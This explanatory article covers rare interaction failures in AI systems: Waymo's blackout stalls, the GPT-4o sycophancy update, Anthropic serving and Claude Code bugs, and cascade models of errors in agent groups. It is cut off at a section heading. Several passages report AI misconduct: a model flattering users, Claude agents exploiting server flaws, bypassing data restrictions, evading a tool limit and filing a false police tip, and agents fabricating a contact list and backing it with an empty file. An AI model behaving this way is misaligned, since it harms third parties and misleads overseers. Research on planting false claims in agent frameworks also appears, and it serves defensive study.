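# Rare catastrophic failures caused by interactions between the parts of AI systems

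## What an interaction failure is

An AI system in use includes a model, its prompts, tools, stored memory, the software that serves it to users, programs that monitor it, the people who supervise it, and often other models. An interaction failure occurs only when two or more conditions or behaviours in such a system are present together. An engineer who checks any one of them alone may find nothing wrong, and the combination may be so rare that it does not occur for years. Researchers studied such failures in aircraft, nuclear plants and chemical plants long before AI systems were widely used, and much of the vocabulary comes from that work. One well-documented case involving AI occurred in a fleet of driverless taxis during a power cut.

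### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire broke out in a San Francisco substation of the utility Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E). The outage began at about 1:09 p.m. and peaked some two hours later, according to T&D World's *PG&E Continues Restoration Efforts Following Substation Fire Impacting 130,000 Customers* (2025). Nearly a third of the city lost power, and the traffic signals there went out. Investigators hired by PG&E blamed the fire on a combination of factors, KTVU reported in *PG&E: Multiple factors led to massive San Francisco outage*.

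Waymo, the Alphabet company that runs driverless taxis in the city, had prepared its cars for dark traffic signals. According to its account of the day, *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the driving software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, where each driver stops and then takes a turn. Sometimes the software also sends a confirmation request to a remote assistant, a staff member who looks at the scene and sends back advice.

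Chinmay Jain, a product director at Waymo, testified at a San Francisco City Hall hearing in March 2026 that the cars got through the early stages of the outage without much trouble, according to The Voice of San Francisco. The head of the city's emergency department told the same hearing that problems with the cars began almost immediately. As the outage continued into the evening, the cars met more dark traffic signals and sent staff more requests than they could answer promptly. Cars waited at junctions for answers, which added to the congestion. Waymo paused the service that evening.

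By Waymo's count, its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that Saturday. Wang (2026) reported in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* that Waymo's data also showed 1,593 stoppages of at least two minutes. Just over 800 cars entered the affected area, so each made about two of these long stops on average.

Each of the behaviours behind this had a sensible reason. In a letter published by Senator Markey's office (2026), Waymo explains that the software may send a request as an extra layer of safety even when it could proceed with confidence. Sharing one pool of assistants uses staff efficiently, because an answer normally takes seconds and the software settles most requests itself before anyone replies. An outside auditor who examined the programme in 2025 found that it followed the industry's best practice. Waymo suspended the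 service late because its protocol was to get riders to their destinations before taking cars off the road.

The problem was how a shared pool of assistants responds to load. Waymo has not published its request rates, so this example uses invented numbers. Seventy assistants who each need 30 seconds per request can clear 140 requests a minute. At 100 or even 130 requests a minute, no lasting queue forms. At 160, the queue grows by 20 every minute, so after 20 minutes 400 requests are waiting and a new one waits nearly three minutes. Rising demand therefore doesn't stop cars until it exceeds what the assistants can handle. Stopped cars then make the problem worse. Smith notes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that pictures from that night show some robotaxis blocking others, so staff might have had to free particular cars first. Smith adds that this is hard to do if the company's systems treat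 each car as independent of the rest.

Waymo's fix was to send the whole fleet information about regional outages. A car that meets a dark traffic signal during such an outage no longer needs to contact remote assistance, Jain told the hearing. This removed one contributor to the December failure, but stuck cars still depended on a limited pool of assistants. On 4 July 2026 dozens of Waymo cars became stranded after a fireworks display, amid dense crowds, a closed bridge and reports of lost phone service. Some ran out of power. In ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026), Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, says that a car without communications cannot get help, and that a few dozen assistants cannot free 100 cars at once. Waymo cited only extreme traffic congestion, so the phone network's role is Koopman's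 inference. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the company paused its San Francisco service again in November, after cars got stuck on flooded streets and caused traffic jams.

### Terms

Engineers who work on dependable computing use a few ordinary words in strict senses. The standard reference, *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, distinguishes the defect in a system, the wrong state that follows from it, and the wrong result that a user sees. The table adapts the paper's terms, adds several more, and applies them all to the blackout.

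| Term | Meaning | In the blackout |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Component | Any part of the working system, people included | The driving software; the remote assistants |
| Behaviour | A regular way in which a component acts | Sending a confirmation request at a dark signal |
| Fault | A defect | A confirmation rule that suited a smaller fleet and smaller outages |
| Error | The wrong state that a fault produces | A queue of requests too long to clear in seconds |
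| Failure | The wrong result, seen from outside | Cars standing in the road |
| Interaction failure | A failure that occurs only when two or more conditions or behaviours are present together | Dark signals across a third of the city, the confirmation rule and a limited staff |
| Cascade | A chain in which the error or overload of one component causes errors in others | Overloaded staff answer late, cars stop, and the stopped cars block more cars |

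A fault can lie dormant for years before it causes an error. Waymo says that its confirmation rule dates from its early deployment and worked well in smaller outages. The defect in the rule caused an error only when a large outage occurred. Many errors also never lead to a failure, as when a queue forms but clears before any car has to wait.

Whether an event is a failure or a fault also depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. A late answer from the remote-assistance centre is a failure of the centre, but an external fault for the car. Avižienis and colleagues define a component as itself a system, so the same event can be both, and a cascade is a series of such events.

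To tell whether a failure is an interaction failure, one can remove its conditions one at a time and see whether it still happens. Waymo's cars coped when the outage was small. No queue could have formed if the cars hadn't sent confirmation requests, and several times the staff would have cleared it. If the cars had stopped at every dark signal regardless of queue or staff, the cause would have been an ordinary defect in the driving software, which a test with one car and one dark signal would have exposed.

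### Component failures and system accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow drew a related distinction in *Normal Accidents* (1984), which grew out of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. In a component-failure accident, a part breaks and causes damage in a way that engineers can readily understand, as when a dam gives way. In a system accident, two or more failures, which may be small, interact in a way that neither the designers nor the operators foresaw.

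In a later encyclopedia article, *Accidents, Normal*, Perrow counts four failures at Three Mile Island. Three of them had happened before, and the fourth was in a newly installed safety device. The staff could easily have handled any one of them on its own. Together they produced correct but misleading instrument readings. The operators then followed their training, which made the situation worse, and more than half of the reactor core melted. Perrow credits someone who arrived about two hours into the accident with the insight that saved the rest of the core.

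Perrow named two properties that make a system prone to such accidents. Interactive complexity means that parts affect one another in ways their designers and operators did not plan or cannot see. Typical signs are feedback loops, parts that serve several others at once, and instruments that show the system's state only indirectly. Tight coupling means that parts have so little slack between them that a problem spreads from one to the next before anyone can step in. In a tightly coupled process, steps cannot be delayed or reordered, and spare staff or equipment exist only where designers planned for them.

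A system can have either property without the other. A dam is tightly coupled but simple. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because a colleague can cover for an absent teacher and most decisions can wait a week. Perrow placed nuclear plants high on both scales and concluded that system accidents in them are rare but inevitable, though other safety researchers dispute this.

The blackout was arguably not a system accident by Perrow's criterion. The cars were clearly coupled, since they all shared the same staff and road, but it is doubtful that the interaction was unforeseen. Psych Safety's *Normal Accidents*, a summary of Perrow's book, distinguishes system accidents from others solely by whether the designers anticipated the interaction. Smith calls the road conditions that night unusual "but still foreseeable", and had already urged companies to plan for overwhelmed remote assistants.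 Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not seem to have failed. Koopman considered the incident an "operational management failure", because the company could not deal with so many cars needing help at once. The blackout is still an interaction failure, because that term does not depend on what anyone foresaw. This definition is more useful for testing, since a combination that engineers foresaw but dismissed as too unlikely does the same damage as one that nobody imagined.

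### AI systems on Perrow's two scales

Early attempts to place AI on these scales differed on coupling. *Regulating for ‘normal AI accidents’* (Maas, 2018) rated many AI applications as both complex and tightly coupled, because their workings are opaque and, in settings such as high-frequency trading, they act too fast for a human supervisor to halt an error. Maas made an exception for cases where a human organisation acts on the output slowly, as a court does with a risk score, because the delay gives people a chance to catch mistakes. *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?* (Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy, 2023) rated the AI of the time as complex but not tightly coupled, because few systems fed one model's output into another, though it expected that to change.

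It has changed, mainly because of agents. An agent is a program that runs a model in a loop. The model writes a command, a tool carries it out, the result goes back to the model as text, and the model writes the next command. A pass through the loop can take seconds, and no person has to read the exchange. Such systems have largely lost the slack behind the 2023 rating. Memory also makes them more complex. A note that an agent saves during one task can change what it does in another, days later, for a user who never saw the note. Agents that run on the same model also share its weaknesses, which is the kind of hidden connection Perrow described.

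Coupling therefore depends on the deployment more than on the model. A model that drafts a letter for a clerk to check is loosely coupled to the world, but giving it the password to a live database would couple it tightly. An essay on AIhub similarly argues that when an agent deletes a production environment, the live version of a service, people made the deletion possible by defining the agent's permissions, designing its training and authorising its deployment.

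The usual way to restore slack is to have a person confirm the system's actions. For a self-driving car joined to a language model, Bianchi and colleagues recommend a confirmation screen that the user must answer before the car acts. Waymo's confirmation requests served a similar purpose at doubtful crossings. But a passenger who answers a screen delays only one car, while Waymo's requests all went to the same pool of staff, so each car's wait depended on the other cars in the queue. Maas warned in 2018 that safety measures add interacting parts, which can fail unnoticed or react in unexpected ways.

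### Rarity, volume and severity

Perrow stressed that everything must come together in just the right way for a system accident to be serious, which is why such accidents are rare. For a product with many users this is little comfort, because what counts is the total:

expected number of failures = probability of failure per use × number of uses

A failure with a one-in-a-million chance per use can be expected about 1,000 times in a billion uses. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports more than 400,000 driverless taxi rides a week, or roughly 21 million a year. At that rate, a failure with a one-in-a-million chance per ride would be expected about 21 times a year.

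The multiplication is valid even if the failures are not independent, but it gives only an average. A small team can deal with a thousand failures spread evenly over a year, which is about three a day. San Francisco's 1,593 long stops happened within hours because one of the conditions, the dark traffic signals, held for hundreds of cars at the same time. Interaction failures can bunch like this whenever many copies of a system share a condition, and the bunching can itself do harm, as it did to the queue.

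Frequency is also separate from severity. Avižienis and colleagues include both in their definition of a dependable system, which must avoid failures "that are more frequent and more severe than is acceptable". A count of failures gives each of a thousand slightly late taxis the same weight as one deadly collision.

By that measure, the blackout was disruptive but not catastrophic. The county transportation authority, SFCTA, lists at least 63 instances in which someone had to retrieve a car manually. At least three cars obstructed emergency services. They delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, which can be fatal, and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that caused the blackout. City staff called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent 53 minutes on hold during one call. Waymo was right when it told the state regulator in January that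 there had been a "small number of instances" of obstruction, as reported in Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026).

An accident needs further conditions to become a catastrophe. Perrow's example is the 1984 gas leak at a chemical plant in Bhopal, India, which killed between 4,000 and 10,000 people. Perrow did not class Bhopal as a system accident, or the Chernobyl explosion, which Bianchi and colleagues cite as confirming the theory, because both came from large and avoidable mistakes. Bhopal was so deadly because a toxic cloud combined with the wind, a dense population nearby and the absence of any warning. The US government later counted 17 releases in the United States over 20 years with the same catastrophic potential, but none met the remaining conditions. Koopman raised a similar worry about San Francisco. If an earthquake had been the cause,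 thousands of stalled robotaxis could have blocked the roads just when rescuers needed them.

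## How acceptable parts combine into a failure

The San Francisco failure began with a fire, but a harmful combination can also form entirely from changes a developer makes to its own product. OpenAI and Anthropic have published detailed accounts of three such cases, which are good evidence of how these combinations form. The harm in all three was limited, mostly to flattering or muddled answers and wasted working time, so they give little indication of how severe such a combination can be.

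### A weakened restraint

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes this to several changes that had each looked beneficial alone.

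The changes affected a stage of training called reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals cover qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and their relative weights shape how the finished model behaves. The April update made better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, among other changes. It also added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. That signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

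Suppose, using invented numbers, that the primary signal scores a flattering answer 5 points below a frank one, and that each of three changes raises the flattering answer's score by 2 points. The flattering answer trails by 3 points after one change and by 1 point after two, but after all three it leads by 1 point and training starts to favour it. An engineer who tested each change alone, and even every pair, would have seen the frank answer score higher every time. Real training is more complicated, but any system that acts on whichever score is higher can switch from one answer to the other in this way.

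*The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), a paper on human judgment in autonomous AI systems, argues that checks on each component cannot replace checks on the whole system. OpenAI did both, since it normally tests many small adjustments independently, merges them into one model and evaluates that model before launch. The merged model did well on offline evaluations, which are test questions run before release, and in an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried it. None of the pre-launch evaluations specifically measured sycophancy. The A/B test relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so a model trained to earn those ratings was likely to do well on it.

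Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because users in the trial liked it, and later called this decision a mistake. The problem was clear by the Sunday after the release. The company changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

It is unclear how much of this failure came from an interaction between the changes. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and says only that each change "may have played a part". It reports no experiment that removed the changes one at a time. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some conversations but had no evidence of a broad effect. The new feedback signal might have been enough to cause the failure by itself, which would make this a more ordinary training mistake.

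### A workaround that hid a second fault

Anthropic's engineers could trace their combination much more exactly because it was in conventional code. The company's model, Claude, produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the serving software picks one of the likelier ones. In December 2024, engineers noticed that when this software ran on TPUs, Google's AI chips, it occasionally dropped the most probable token at a setting where it should always have picked that token. They added a workaround.

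Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* attributes the loss to a mismatch in number formats. The model calculated its probabilities in a 16-bit format. The compiler, which translates code into instructions for the chip, converted some operations to a more precise 32-bit format because the chip handles that format natively. Two operations that should have agreed on the most probable token could then disagree, and the token dropped out of consideration.

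On 26 August 2025, engineers deployed a rewrite that dealt with the mismatch. They also removed the workaround because they believed its cause was gone. But the workaround had been hiding another fault. The software used an approximate method to find the most probable tokens quickly, and a compiler bug sometimes made that method return completely wrong results. This happened only with certain model configurations and batch sizes (a batch is the group of requests that a server processes together). Once the workaround was gone, those wrong results reached users.

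The rewrite was a reasonable repair of the fault that the engineers knew about. They could hardly have tested for the return of a second fault they had never seen, and nothing in the workaround's history suggested that it had a second use. The usual advice to replace temporary patches with proper fixes therefore carries a risk, because a patch that has run for eight months may also be suppressing another fault.

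The bug was also hard to find. Its effects depended on which operations ran before and after it, and even on whether debugging tools were on. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Removing conditions one at a time is a good way to identify an interaction failure, but it works badly when inspecting the system changes one of those conditions. Anthropic eventually replaced the approximate method with an exact one, which had become efficient enough to use.

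### Rare states and the routes into them

Some faults do harm only when the system is in an unusual state, so a change that makes that state more common also makes the harm more common. A routine change had this effect on another of Anthropic's bugs that summer. From 5 August 2025, the company's routing software sent about 0.8% of requests for the Claude Sonnet 4 model to the wrong servers, which engineers had set up for an upcoming version that could handle much longer inputs. On 29 August, engineers made a routine adjustment to the load balancing, which spreads requests across servers, and it happened to send more short requests to the long-input servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the error affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests, 20 times the original share.

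The harm varied across users and cloud services. Routing was "sticky", so once a user's request had gone to the wrong server, the next one was likely to go there too. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had at least one message misrouted, while others noticed nothing. The share of requests misrouted peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's cloud service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's, where a test would probably have found no problem.

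Anthropic saw complaints rise sharply on 29 August but did not at first connect them with the load-balancing change. Its evaluations had missed the decline in quality, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. A third bug, a misconfiguration, was putting Thai or Chinese characters into some English answers. The three bugs had different symptoms on different platforms, so together they looked like random variation.

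In spring 2026, Claude Code had a fault that users could trigger only by resuming a session after leaving it idle for more than an hour. The agent normally keeps a record of its earlier reasoning so that it can refer back to why it made each edit. The service also caches recently processed text, which makes the next request cheaper, but drops that text after a period of inactivity. Because a session resumed after an hour would have to be processed again anyway, Anthropic's engineers decided to clear the old reasoning once, when the session resumed, to reduce the user's cost.

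The code Anthropic released on 26 March affected only users who had taken a long break, but it then cleared the agent's older reasoning on every later turn. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains that each turn left the agent with only its most recent block of reasoning, so it kept working with less and less record of why it had acted as it had. Users saw it forget things, repeat itself and choose odd tools. The repeated clearing also caused cache misses, which probably explain separate complaints that usage limits were running out too fast.

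The change had passed human and automated code reviews, unit tests (which check small pieces of code separately), end-to-end tests of the whole product, and use by Anthropic's own staff. After complaints arrived, two unrelated experiments made the bug hard to reproduce. One changed how messages queued on internal servers. The other changed how the program displayed the model's reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, including those where engineers were testing versions meant for the public. Finding the cause took more than a week. The 2024 workaround had also masked a bug, but before anyone was looking for it.

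Anthropic later gave the faulty change to its automated reviewer. Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug when it could also read the other code repositories involved, and the older Opus 4.6 did not. The bug came from an interaction between the agent's context handling and two other parts of the product, so a reviewer who saw only one of these parts had little chance of noticing it. This suggests that a capable model with access to more of the code can catch some interaction failures before release, although the test was retrospective and covered a single bug.

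Plain English instructions can also interact. On 16 April, Anthropic told Claude Code to use no more than 25 words between tool calls and, for most tasks, no more than 100 in a final answer. Weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality. Engineers then removed lines from the instructions to measure the effect of each, using a wider set of evaluations, and one evaluation showed a 3% drop. Anthropic says the new line reduced quality in combination with other changes to the instructions. Removing one line at a time shows the effect of that line while all the others are present, but it doesn't show which of the others the effect depends on. To find that out, engineers would have to remove lines in pairs or larger groups.

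An ordinary bad decision in early March also added to the complaints. Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning to make Claude Code faster, and users disliked the trade. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* lists three reasons why internal checks missed the problems: staff used different builds from the public, the caching bug appeared only in stale sessions, and the evaluations were too narrow to detect a 3% drop. Each gap is easy to understand, and the fault with the most complicated conditions got through at least two of them.

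### Persistence on the live internet

An agent's habits can combine with its surroundings in the same way, and the results can affect people who never chose to use it. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude took unintended actions on real websites. It exploited basic software flaws to run commands on servers, submitted sensitive forms, bypassed restrictions on data, and used link-shortening services to get around a limit in one of its own tools. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), most of these were forms of what the company calls persistence, in which Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping when it could not complete a task as given.

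Users want an agent to persist up to a point, for example by trying another tool when one fails. Many of the known cases came from evaluations in which the task was also blocked, the instructions did not say clearly where to stop, and the agent had a live internet connection. Each of these conditions had an ordinary explanation. Park's Korean summary of the report, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), explains that developers usually run web-search tests on the real internet because a realistic imitation is hard to build and results must be comparable with those of other models. Anthropic also runs each task hundreds or thousands of times to get a reliable average. This repetition brings out rare behaviour, but on a live connection it also gives that behaviour many chances to affect a real website.

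On 18 July 2026, the model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site for unsolved murders while inventing and performing example tasks on randomly selected web pages. The tip was marked as spam in the site's records and never reached the police. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reports that they learned of it only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. Late detection allows a harmful combination of conditions to recur before anyone can remove one of them, although it did not cause this tip.

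The model's behaviour was partly to blame, since a well-behaved agent would stop at a restriction whether or not it was online. Anthropic is changing its training to make models less likely to work around restrictions. Training may even have taught the habit, if it ever rewarded a model for getting round an obstacle. But the behaviour could affect the outside world only because the test environment had a live internet connection. In a sealed environment, the same persistence would have produced only a strange log entry. Anthropic first cut live internet access from all its internal evaluations while it checked its security and monitoring. It judged that the known cases had minimal real-world impact.

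### Counting the combinations

These cases raise the question of how many such combinations a system might contain. A simplified example gives a sense of scale. Imagine a system in which 40 unusual conditions can arise, such as a stale session, an odd batch size or a tool that returns an error. Each is present in 1% of runs, independently of the others. The number of ways to choose three of them is

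(40 × 39 × 38) ÷ (3 × 2 × 1) = 9,880

and the probability that any particular three are present in the same run is

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1 in 1,000,000

Suppose that one triple in a hundred is harmful, so there are about 99 harmful triples. Together they cause a failure in about 99 runs per million, or roughly one in 10,000. Finding and fixing one of them removes only about 1% of the failures, so halving the failure rate would take about 50 fixes.

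Three or more of the conditions coincide in about one run in 133, so unusual combinations occur often. But any particular combination is so rare that a tester who samples runs at random would need millions to be likely to encounter it. Engineers can instead use designs called covering arrays to choose a manageable number of test cases that together include every combination of three conditions.

The failures would also look unrelated. With 10,000 runs a day, this system would fail about once a day, but a given harmful triple would recur only about every 100 days. On average, no triple would repeat until about the thirteenth failure. Until then, each failure would look like a one-off, and a team could reasonably close it as unlikely to happen again.

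Pairs and groups of four obey the same arithmetic. The table again assumes that one combination in a hundred is harmful.

| Conditions needed together | Possible combinations | How often each occurs | Failures per million runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 780 | 1 in 10,000 runs | 780 |
| 3 | 9,880 | 1 in a million runs | 99 |
| 4 | 91,390 | 1 in 100 million runs | 9 |

At first, pairs cause most of the failures. But only about eight pairs are harmful, and each turns up once in 10,000 runs, so a team with a busy product can find and fix them fairly soon. Fixing them removes most of the failures and may make the work seem nearly done. The remaining failures come mainly from the 99 triples, and fixing a triple prevents far fewer failures than fixing a pair.

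Eliminating individual conditions or making them less common is more efficient than addressing harmful triples one at a time. Each condition belongs to 741 triples, about seven of them harmful, so eliminating one condition prevents 7.5% of the three-way failures. Making every condition half as common cuts those failures to an eighth. Some conditions can't be eliminated, such as users leaving sessions idle.

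### Testing the assumptions

The assumption of independence is the more dangerous of the two, because unusual conditions often share a cause. Suppose that one run in a hundred falls in a busy period, when each condition is present 10% of the time, and that the conditions are slightly rarer in other runs, so each still averages 1% overall. Failures now occur in about one run in 1,100, nine times as often as before, and more than nine in ten of them fall within the busy periods. An engineer who measured only how common each condition was would see no difference from the original system. The San Francisco power cut created such a busy period by causing dark signals, confirmation requests and congestion at once.

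Dependence can also make failures rarer. Some conditions exclude each other, so triples that contain both never occur. Masking also complicates the count, because a combination may do harm only while something else is absent. The caching bug needed a stale session, the faulty code, and the absence of the display change that suppressed it. A list of the conditions present would miss that last requirement.

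The harmful share of one in a hundred is invented, and the accounts from OpenAI and Anthropic give no basis for estimating a real one. If the share were one in a thousand, about ten triples would be harmful, the system would fail once in 100,000 runs, and each fix would remove a tenth of the failures. The low value of a single fix also depends on all the triples being equally common. If three conditions were each present in 10% of runs and their combination was harmful, that triple would cause about ten times as many failures as the 99 rare ones together, and fixing it would remove about 90% of the total. Many harmful triples may also share a component, such as the same overloaded staff or the same faulty compiler, in which case a single repair could eliminate many of them.

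A team's early fixes may therefore do far more good than the example suggests. Later fixes, made after the common and clustered combinations are gone, should resemble the example. The harmful share also changes during that work. Anthropic's rewrite in August 2025 repaired one fault and exposed another, and every new feature brings new conditions. Adding one rare condition to a system that already has 40 creates 780 new triples. If one in a hundred is harmful, that adds about eight harmful triples, so a release that also fixes one leaves the system with about seven more than before.

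## How an error spreads and grows

Harmful interactions often begin with one small error, such as a false statement in a message or a late answer. The damage depends on how the rest of the system responds. An agent may accept the false statement as fact and base later work on it. One late answer may lead to a flood of repeated requests to a busy service, and automated programs may keep reacting to one another in a loop that nothing stops.

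### A mistake accepted as fact

Ordinary software rejects a word where it expects a date, but an agent that receives a plausible sentence often has no comparable way to tell that something is wrong. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with an imaginary travel assistant. A contractor asks a company chatbot for a flight to Sydney. The chatbot passes the request to a booking agent in plain text, without a departure airport or a class of seat. The booking agent fills the gaps with assumptions that are usually correct, but this time it buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport. A form with a field for each detail would have prevented this, because the booking agent would have found two empty fields and asked for the missing details.

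A real case occurred in mid-2025 in the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a group chat and files. While four agents were organising an event, OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people. When o3 asked Claude Sonnet to look up the list, Sonnet created an empty file with a suitable name. Every agent that later found the file treated it as proof that the list existed. The four agents spent four days searching for the list, although people repeatedly told them it did not exist. Reid and colleagues report that each agent lost more than eight hours before a person ended the search.

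### The branching model

A simple model shows why most such mistakes come to nothing and a few get out of hand. Suppose that each error causes R further errors on average. The first error causes R more, those cause R × R, and so on. If R is below 1, the average number of errors in a cascade, including the first, is

1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R)

The table assumes that the number of further errors varies randomly around R (specifically, that it follows a Poisson distribution).

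| R | Mean cascade size | Cascades that stop at the first error | Cascades of more than 100 errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 2 | 61% | Practically none |
| 0.9 | 10 | 41% | 1.7% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 37% | 7.1% |

The typical cascade hardly changes as R approaches 1. When R rises from 0.9 to 0.99, the share of cascades that stop at the first error falls by only four percentage points, but the mean number of errors per cascade grows tenfold. Nearly all of that growth comes from a few very large cascades. At R = 0.99, about one cascade in 60 exceeds 1,000 errors, and these cascades contain about three-quarters of all the errors. A team that reviewed a dozen recent incidents would probably not notice that anything had changed.

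Small changes to a system also matter far more when R is near 1. Increasing R by a tenth raises the mean cascade size from 2 to 2.2 if R starts at 0.5, but from 10 to 100 if it starts at 0.9. Adding agents can easily raise R. If four agents read each message and each has a 20% chance of repeating a mistake in it, R is 0.8. A fifth reader raises R to 1, and a sixth raises it to 1.2. Above 1, a cascade can continue until it has reached every component it can affect, though many still die out early by chance, including about 82% at R = 1.1.

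### Networks that absorb most shocks

The branching model treats each error as acting alone. *A simple model of global cascades on random networks* (Watts, 2002) instead studies a random network in which each node switches on once the share of its neighbours that are on reaches a threshold. If the threshold is 18%, a single active neighbour can switch on any node with five neighbours or fewer, because one in five is 20%. One in six is only about 17%, so nodes with six or more neighbours stay off until more than one neighbour is on.

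A small shock can spread across a large network only if the easily tipped nodes form a connected cluster that extends through the network. Once that cluster switches on, many stable nodes have several active neighbours and switch on too. In sparse networks, this process produces cascades of every size, and the best-connected nodes are by far the most likely to start large ones.

In dense networks, most nodes have too many neighbours for a change in one to tip them, so nearly every shock dies out at once. But if a shock reaches the cluster of easily tipped nodes, the many connections spread it to almost the whole network. Watts ran 1,000 trials on networks of 1,000 nodes with about six neighbours each, and started each trial by switching on a single node. In one trial the cascade crossed the whole network, and in the rest it stayed tiny. No one could have predicted from the starting shock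 which trial would produce the large cascade.

Extra connections protect a node in this model because they dilute any one signal. In the branching model they add risk, since each extra reader gives a mistake another chance to spread. The better model for a group of agents depends on how they handle conflicting messages. An agent that compares ten answers and takes the most common one resembles a node in a dense network, while an agent that builds on whatever it receives is closer to the branching model.

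### Errors planted in groups of agents

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, measured how one false claim spreads through groups of language-model agents. In their mathematical model, β is the chance per round that an agent adopts the claim from another agent whose output it reads. The chance per round that an agent drops the claim is δ. A third quantity, ρ(A), depends on who reads whom and acts as an effective number of readers (mathematically, it is the largest eigenvalue of the table of connections). A newly introduced claim grows if

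β × ρ(A) > δ

This is the branching condition in another form. An agent passes the claim to β × ρ(A) others per round and keeps it for 1/δ rounds on average, so R is β × ρ(A) ÷ δ. In a group of six agents that all read one another, ρ(A) is 5. If the chance of adopting the claim (β) is 10% each round and the chance of dropping it (δ) is 50%, R is 1.

The condition can mislead when agents form a one-way chain, where no agent's output ever comes back to it. In that case ρ(A) is zero, so the formula never predicts growth, even though a claim can still pass to every later agent. Xie and colleagues describe the ratio as a heuristic for early analysis, not a calibrated predictor of risk.

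The researchers ran their main test on six popular frameworks, which are software kits for connecting agents. They gave the first agent instructions containing a plausible but outdated notice about a change of data source. In five of the six frameworks, every agent adopted the claim, including in some groups where one agent's job was to review the work. When the researchers fitted their model to several arrangements of agents, the estimated chance of dropping the claim was 2.5% per round or less. This was a severe test, though, since models generally treat their standing instructions as reliable.

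Two other results show that the spread of a false claim also depends on where it enters the system and how it is worded. In frameworks where a central agent directs several workers, a false claim planted in the central agent reached the whole group, but one planted in a worker reached only 10% to 16% of it. Wording mattered even more. A plainly worded false claim inserted into ordinary messages rarely survived into the final result. When the researchers made it look like a credible part of the work, it survived in at least three-quarters of runs in five frameworks, and in about a third to a half of runs in the sixth. The connections between agents were the same in both tests, so R cannot depend on those connections alone. An accidental error is probably more dangerous the more plausible it sounds.

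Xie and colleagues also built a defence that sits between the agents. It splits each message into separate claims and compares them with a record of confirmed ones. It passes on claims that agree with the record and returns those that contradict it to the sender for rewriting. Depending on the setting, it either labels the remaining claims as uncertain or checks them against other evidence. On average, the defence kept the false claim out of the final result in 89% of runs at its fastest setting and 94% at its strictest, although the rate was only 58% for one combination of framework and wording. Asking each agent to check its own work kept the false claim out in 32% of runs. The strictest setting used more than four times as many tokens per successful run as self-checking.

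Another experiment removed parts of the defence. When the defence could still detect errors but could not block a claim or send it back, it kept the false claim out in only 3.1% of runs, compared with 2.2% with no defence at all.

In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) asked whether measurements of individual agents can predict how a whole group responds. They ran each workflow twice on the same question, once normally and once with an added error. Another language model scored how much each agent's input and output differed between the two runs. The researchers used these scores to estimate how changes in earlier messages alter an agent's input, and how changes in its input alter its output. Their method, REPA, combines these estimates along the connections between agents to predict the change in the final output.

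Tests of REPA used three Qwen models, six workflows, and questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles. REPA's predicted ranking of conditions, from least to most affected, had a correlation of 0.84 with the measured ranking, where 1 would be a perfect match. Direct regression, which predicts the final change from the initial one and ignores the agents in between, reached 0.47. The ranking therefore seems to depend mostly on what happens at intermediate agents, which developers can measure. REPA did much less well at predicting the size of the change. Its average error was 0.22 to 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, only slightly better than direct regression's 0.25 to 0.26.

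The same experiments suggest that a single mistake does not always take over a group. The accuracy of final answers fell by only about 2 to 4 percentage points on average when one agent received the error, but by 16 to 27 points when the error was in the input that all the agents shared. An error in shared input affects every agent from the start, so it hardly has to spread, and there is no unaffected agent to notice a disagreement.

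These small losses are compatible with the near-total spread in *From Spark to Fire*. Xie and colleagues counted agents that adopted a particular claim, while Yu and colleagues counted wrong final answers, and a group can repeat a false claim that does not affect its answer. Some of the Qwen workflows were also wrong most of the time before anyone added an error. One that used the 14-billion-parameter model answered only 34% of questions correctly, which limited how far an added error could lower its accuracy.

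### Agents that correct one another

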